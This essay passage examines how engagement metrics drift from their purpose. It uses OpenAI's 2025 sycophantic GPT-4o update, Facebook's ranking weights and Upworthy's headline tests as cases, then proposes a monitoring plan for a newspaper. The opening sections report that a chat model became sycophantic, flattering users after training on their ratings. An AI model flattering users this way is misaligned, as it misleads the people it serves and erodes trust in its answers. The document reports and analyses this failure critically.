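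OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the sycophantic update. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the test results over their impression and released the update.

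By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Upworthy's headline tests were also limited by their focus on short-term feedback.

A New York Times investigation, syndicated in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gives a less flattering account. In it, four employees say that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version that won. The Decoder, summarising the investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found that version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If OpenAI is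 right, it failed mainly because it had no sycophancy test before launch, even though staff had discussed the risk, whereas the employees' account would mean it knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a burst of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Their conversations with ChatGPT took place before the April update, so restoring the previous version could not have removed the whole problem.

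OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good, which it had declined to do in April.

### What made people act

Facebook responded fastest when it was losing users. In April 2018, staff found that MSI was hurting daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook was relying less on MSI and showing more video in 11 countries. The January change was supposed to reduce passive video, among other things, so the company gave up part of its stated aim within months. It took about three years to act fully on the warning about emoji reactions, a problem that did not threaten user numbers. Upworthy also made its largest changes after its audience had collapsed.

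Intense publicity helped. Altman publicly called the new GPT-4o "too sycophantic and annoying", according to *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). Facebook expanded its tests on political posts after criticism of its role in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, though user surveys also influenced that decision. Staff deciding whether an angry reaction should be worth zero or half a point asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. NewsWhip's report was public in March 2019, but no one has traced any change to it.

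Who could make the decision also mattered. O'Leary had the authority to restrict clickbait at Upworthy and did so within about two months of arriving. Facebook's researchers could document a problem but needed executives to approve a fix. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) quotes Alex Stamos, the company's former head of security, as saying that its social science teams had "run into the power of" the teams responsible for growth and policy.

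OpenAI's decision was easier in one respect, because the update was only days old and the previous version was ready to use. Facebook's points had been in place long enough to seem normal. Will Oremus, who helped report the story of the angry reaction, thought the original choice of five points was aggressive but defensible. In comments quoted by Poynter, he said that this arbitrary choice became the status quo and the burden shifted to the staff who wanted to change it.

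## Setting up checks that would detect drift early

Facebook took years to act fully on its staff's evidence of harm, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how much evidence would be enough. A newsroom or platform can avoid arguing about this later by writing down what harm would look like, how staff will measure it and who must respond.

Reviewing the proxy metric alone won't reveal the harm. Chartbeat's *Does headline testing lose value over time?* examined more than a million headline tests on its customers' sites. When a site began testing, a headline other than the original won about 65 per cent of the time, and the average winner raised engagement by about 45 per cent. Two years later both figures were the same, and sites were running five times as many tests. Chartbeat concludes that the average publisher was getting more than five times as much engagement from testing. Some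 of the 45 per cent is presumably luck. A newsroom would also see equally steady gains if all its headlines were slowly tiring its readers, and the analysis can't show whether readers learned anything.

### A plan for one newspaper

The table sets out a plan for an imaginary city newspaper with 500,000 monthly readers and 2,500 stories a quarter. The thresholds are only examples.

| Step | What staff do | When someone must act |
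|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Write down what readers should gain and what failure would look like | Sets the terms for the other checks |
| Slow measure | Test what people learn from 360 random stories a quarter | Correct answers fall by 5 points |
| Correlation | Compare those results with clicks, and also test the 50 most-clicked stories | The correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, or the top 50 score below average |
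| Holdout | Give 38,000 readers untested headlines for a year | Other readers return less often, by 1 point |
| Reader survey | Ask random visitors one fixed question | Ratings fall by more than chance would explain |
| Blind review | Rate 200 headlines a quarter without seeing traffic | Fewer than half state the main fact |
| Distributor share | Record where visits come from each month | One outside site sends over 30 per cent |
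| Named person | Choose an editor with the power to stop headline tests | Within 14 days of any confirmed alarm |

The purpose has to be narrow enough for staff to tell when they are failing. "Informing the public" is too vague, but staff can test whether "people who see our headlines about the city council can say what it decided." Editors should choose signs of failure that could get worse while clicks rise. They should also date the document, so that nobody can rewrite it to fit the results.

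### Measuring what people learn

Finding out what people learned is slow and expensive, so the newspaper does it only for a random sample. Staff could show some paid participants only a headline and others the headline and story, then ask both groups the same factual question. The headline-only group represents the many people who never click.

The sample should include headlines that editors rejected. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) warns that it is hard to work out how quality relates to engagement from only the posts that a ranking algorithm selected. If an editor publishes any story that is either important or clickable, all the unimportant stories that get published will be clickable. Importance and clicks will then seem to conflict among the published stories, even if they are unrelated among all the stories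 written.

To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 between two quarters, at the 5 per cent significance level, the newspaper needs this many stories in each:

n = 3 + 2 × [2.80 / (artanh 0.3 − artanh 0.1)]² ≈ 360

The 2.80 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The artanh function converts correlations to a scale where chance errors are about the same size whatever the correlation. Having few answers per story weakens the measured correlation, so staff should collect the same number for each story every quarter.

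A platform that compares users instead of stories also has to allow for how much each person sees. Someone who scrolls past a thousand posts will click more than someone who sees ten, and is probably also more likely to come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examined users who had been active at most one day a week. Several shallow kinds of engagement predicted more activity later, but they predicted less once the paper controlled for the number of items users had seen. Saving items still predicted more activity after this control.

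Staff should compare the average learning score of the most-clicked stories with the average for all stories, because the correlation between clicks and learning can disappear among top scorers even when clicks are a good guide overall. If clicks and learning both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3, the top 2 per cent of stories by clicks should score about 0.73 standard deviations above average for learning (0.3 × 2.42). A score below average would mean that the most-clicked stories inform people less than ordinary stories do. Facebook had a similar result in 2020, according to an internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Users were less likely than average to call posts in the top 1 or 2 per cent by reach "good for the world", and more likely to call them bad for it.

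### Keeping a holdout

A holdout is a random group of people from whom a company withholds a change for a long time to measure its slow effects. At the newspaper, the holdout would see the headlines editors wrote before any testing. Staff should assign readers by account if possible, because a reader assigned by cookie could switch groups after deleting it.

Suppose 40 per cent of the holdout return within a month and the newspaper wants to know if tested headlines cut that to 39 per cent. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, each group needs

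n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 0.01² ≈ 37,500

so 38,000 leaves a small margin. Detecting a fall of half a point would take about 150,000 people in each group. If the newspaper compared the holdout with all its other readers instead of an equal group, about 20,000 people would be enough to detect the one-point fall.

Before comparing results, staff should check the sizes of the groups for a sample ratio mismatch. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes the usual method, a chi-squared test. For each group, staff square the difference between the actual and planned numbers, divide by the planned number, and add up the results. If they planned for 3,500 people in each of two groups and got 4,000 and 3,000:

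500²/3,500 + 500²/3,500 ≈ 143

If assignment is working correctly, chance will produce a value above 10.83 only once in a thousand experiments. Even a split of 3,638 to 3,362 would exceed that threshold, so a value of 143 almost certainly means that something is broken.

This calculation assumes that staff check once. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a version for people who want to keep checking as visitors arrive. In very large experiments, the test will also flag a difference of 0.1 per cent, which is too small to matter in practice. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) therefore sets a minimum gap for raising an alarm.

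### What long experiments have found

Google's research on search advertising is an early model for this kind of monitoring. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company measured whether people gradually learn to ignore ads. Researchers first showed two groups identical pages to confirm that the groups behaved alike. Then, usually for about three months, one group saw a different number or selection of ads. Finally, both groups saw identical pages again, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked on ads had to come from habits formed during the experiment.

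To avoid waiting months for a result, the researchers also picked a new group each day from people who normally saw the ordinary pages, and showed them the changed pages for that day only. By comparing these people with the long-term group, they saw habits changing while the experiment was still running.

Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that this was good for both users and the business, though a short test might have favoured more ads. It also reports that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on, including the pages those ads led to.

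A newspaper could copy this design by showing one group of readers teasing headlines for three months and then showing all readers plain ones. If the first group then clicked on the plain headlines less than other readers did, the teasing headlines had probably put them off. Upworthy's own tests could not have shown this effect.

Most changes don't need such a long experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that long-term effects rarely go in the opposite direction from short-term ones. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 per cent of cases.

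But the specialists named content quality as an exception, and quality is what a newsroom most needs to check. Facebook turned off some of its quality safeguards for a random group of users, and the ones against clickbait and ad-filled pages had the largest effect. After a month these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

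The specialists estimated that a change in social media ranking takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect keeps approaching its final size at that rate, a three-month experiment would capture 88 per cent of it and a six-month one 98 per cent. Some effects take longer, as Facebook found with clickbait, so the newspaper's holdout lasts a year.

A long holdout can also provide evidence against a suspected cause. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared Facebook users who had seen no ads in their feeds, as part of a nine-year experiment, with other users. In a sample of 53,083 people, it found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook. In a presentation with the same title, Collis explains that platforms keep such holdout groups to measure the combined effect of many changes.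 However, a bad result doesn't show which change caused it.

Holdouts can also be unfair to the people in them. Meta's *Integrity holdouts* describes exempting a small amount of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure how well enforcement works, so some users may see harmful posts that Meta could have removed. A news holdout that gives some readers plain headlines for a year does them much less harm.

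Return visits are still only a proxy, because people may keep coming back to a newspaper that teaches them nothing.

### Asking readers

Surveys can find dissatisfied readers before they leave, if those readers get the chance to answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied. The app asks on about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2 per cent of those requests, so a million views bring fewer than 100 answers. The app also waits until someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video. On a news site, that rule would leave out many readers misled by a headline, because they would already have left.

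In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta avoided that bias by surveying people at random, whether they had watched a video or skipped it. They adjusted the results for the kinds of people who tended not to respond. They compared three questions, each with more than 58,000 answers from 18 countries. Using people's answers about whether they were likely to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of predictions about next-day visits from 78 to 83 per cent. Answers about whether a video was worth their time, or matched their interests, made no significant difference.

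The question about returning suits a platform that wants people to return. A newspaper that wants to inform its readers would need to ask something else, such as whether the story told them what its headline led them to expect.

Surveys can also show how poor the existing proxies are. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's older rules predicted that a video matched someone's interests, they were right only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on survey answers was right 63.2 per cent of the time. In a test on more than 10 million users, ranking videos partly by that model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Meta would have had less reason to publicise a test in which satisfaction and engagement conflicted.

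The wording of a survey question can change the answers. Specialists told Cunningham and colleagues that people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and that most ratings out of five are fours and fives. A company can also try different questions until one supports a decision it already wants to make, so the newspaper should settle on its wording before collecting any results.

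General questions about satisfaction are less useful, because the answers hardly change. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5 per cent. A newspaper would need a very large sample to detect a change that small, so it should ask about particular stories.

### Reviewing headlines without the traffic figures

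Reviewers should rate headlines without seeing the traffic, because they may be more lenient if they know a headline drew many clicks. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) distinguishes clickbait as a style from clickbait as whatever gets the most clicks. Reviewers asked to spot "clickbait" could apply either definition, so it is clearer to ask them whether the headline states the story's main fact.

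If the newspaper checks 200 headlines a quarter, it has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 46 per cent in the share that pass the check. If two reviewers each spend three minutes on every headline, this takes 20 hours a quarter. Staff should mix in some undated headlines from earlier quarters. If reviewers start rating those headlines differently than before, their standards have changed.

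Some evidence suggests that quality ratings add information that clicks miss. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Iizuka and colleagues on Japan's most popular news app, where experts helped sort articles by quality. Low-quality articles often had high click-through rates, but people were less likely to finish them. When the app recommended only high-quality articles to a random group of users, clicks and sales rose.

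Holzleitner and colleagues ran a test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, which let a personalised algorithm determine 20 per cent of each article's ranking score for a month. They measured clicks, reading time, how many different articles people read, and how concentrated reading was on the most popular ones. All of these improved. Checking variety alongside clicks improves on measuring traffic alone, though it doesn't show whether anyone understood the news better.

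### Depending on one distributor

To limit a newspaper's dependence on any one platform, managers can ask how much traffic they could tolerate losing. If the largest distributor halved its referrals, a site that relied on it for 30 per cent of visits would lose 15 per cent of its traffic, while one that relied on it for 60 per cent would lose 30. Pew Research Center (2014) reported that half of BuzzFeed's traffic from desktop and laptop computers came through Facebook. A high share indicates risk but doesn't show that the journalism has become worse.

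### Naming someone who must act

A check for drift is useless if everyone can ignore its results. TIME describes Facebook employees who proposed limiting "manufactured virality", the spread of unoriginal posts through reshares. They expected that this would not reduce daily use or harm free speech. After presenting the idea to Zuckerberg, they told colleagues that they were "deprioritizing" it in favour of projects with a clearer benefit. He may have had good reasons, but no rule required anyone to record them.

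At the newspaper, the named editor would have to pause headline testing within 14 days of a confirmed alarm or publish a reason for continuing. That editor's pay should not depend on traffic.

### A reconstruction of Upworthy in 2013

The following hypothetical assumes that Upworthy adopted the newspaper's plan in January 2013, when its archived tests begin, and that someone looked at the results promptly.

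| Check | Earliest likely alarm | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor share | January | Facebook already sent more than 30 per cent of visits |
| Blind review | End of March | Fewer than half the headlines stated the main fact |
| Sample ratio | Late June | Some of the first faulty tests were badly unbalanced |
| Reader survey | Autumn | Upworthy used questions that Facebook published in August |
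| Holdout | End of September | It began in July with working random assignment, and the harm appeared within three months |

The distributor check could have detected the drift first, but the available traffic figures don't go back far enough to confirm this. Upworthy still depended on Facebook in early 2014, when a spokeswoman told Digiday that the company wasn't too concerned about swings in its audience.

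The sample-ratio alarm has the best support, because the uneven view counts survive in the archive. Based on the dates Matias gives, the 7,004 suspect tests ran over 200 days, or about 35 a day. At a threshold of one in a thousand, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a month, and two on the same day about once every four and a half years. A few bad tests in one day would therefore have been enough reason for engineers to look for a fault.

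But that alarm would not have stopped the drift. Fixing the random assignment would have made Upworthy better at finding the most-clicked headlines, which might have made its headlines more teasing.

The blind review is the check most likely to have caught the real problem, but it would have worked only with a fixed minimum. Upworthy wrote curiosity-gap headlines from the start, so reviewers who looked only for a decline might have found none.

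A holdout would have been harder to run. Upworthy's visitors mostly followed links from Facebook, so perhaps only 10 per cent returned within a month. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9.75 per cent, the same proportional drop as from 40 to 39, takes about 224,000 people in each group. The two groups together would have been about 9 per cent of Upworthy's roughly 5 million readers in early 2013, but less than 1 per cent of its 46.7 million visitors that October. The fault in the random assignment could also have mixed up the groups, so engineers would have had to fix it first. A holdout could control only the headlines on Upworthy's own pages, since people saw the Facebook posts before they reached the site.

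The survey would have been easy to start in August, when Kacholia published the questions Facebook had used to judge quality. One was "Would you complain about seeing this content in your News Feed?" Upworthy could have asked a random sample of people who saw its posts, including those who didn't click.

Even with these alarms, managers might not have acted. In February 2014, after two months of falling traffic, Koechley pointed out that the site still had more visitors than in October. Business Insider agreed that the overall trend was positive, because the audience had grown from 5 million to 50 million in a year. Few managers would change their headlines during growth like that unless they had committed to doing so beforehand.

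### False alarms, gaming and cost

Running several checks produces false alarms, which staff would soon learn to ignore. The newspaper makes six statistical comparisons a quarter, counting the most-clicked stories separately. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 per cent a quarter and 71 per cent a year.

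Requiring a second failure on fresh data before anyone has to act cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 1.5 per cent a quarter. But if each check has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real problem, the chance of detecting it twice in a row is 64 per cent. The newspaper could raise that chance by collecting a larger sample the second time.

A check can also become a target. A specialist consulted by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform where people active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If staff start notifying everyone on the seventh day, the first number rises and no longer predicts the second. Meta's survey has a similar weakness. Predicted answers to it now help to rank videos, so the ratings are no longer independent of what the software optimises. The newspaper should keep its factual questions out of bonuses and ranking software, and write new ones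 each quarter.

Small newsrooms can't afford all of this. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024) estimated that recruiting and paying enough people to test one ranking algorithm would cost about $50,000. Even a free survey needs people willing to answer it. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research newsletter that measures each topic with a single question, and whose team was still considering whether it would have to offer readers an incentive.

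A site with few readers can randomise days instead of people. Gwern, who runs Gwern.net, switched banner ads on and off by the day for nine months and found that they reduced total traffic substantially. Randomising by day captured effects that an ordinary A/B test would miss, such as readers sharing fewer links with one another. This method is less suited to detecting slow fatigue, because the same readers see both versions. Longer blocks of days would help, but a newsroom that switched monthly would have only 12 blocks to compare after a year.

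A newsroom that has time for only two checks should probably choose the blind review and the distributor share. The first takes about 20 hours a quarter, and the second uses figures that most sites already collect.
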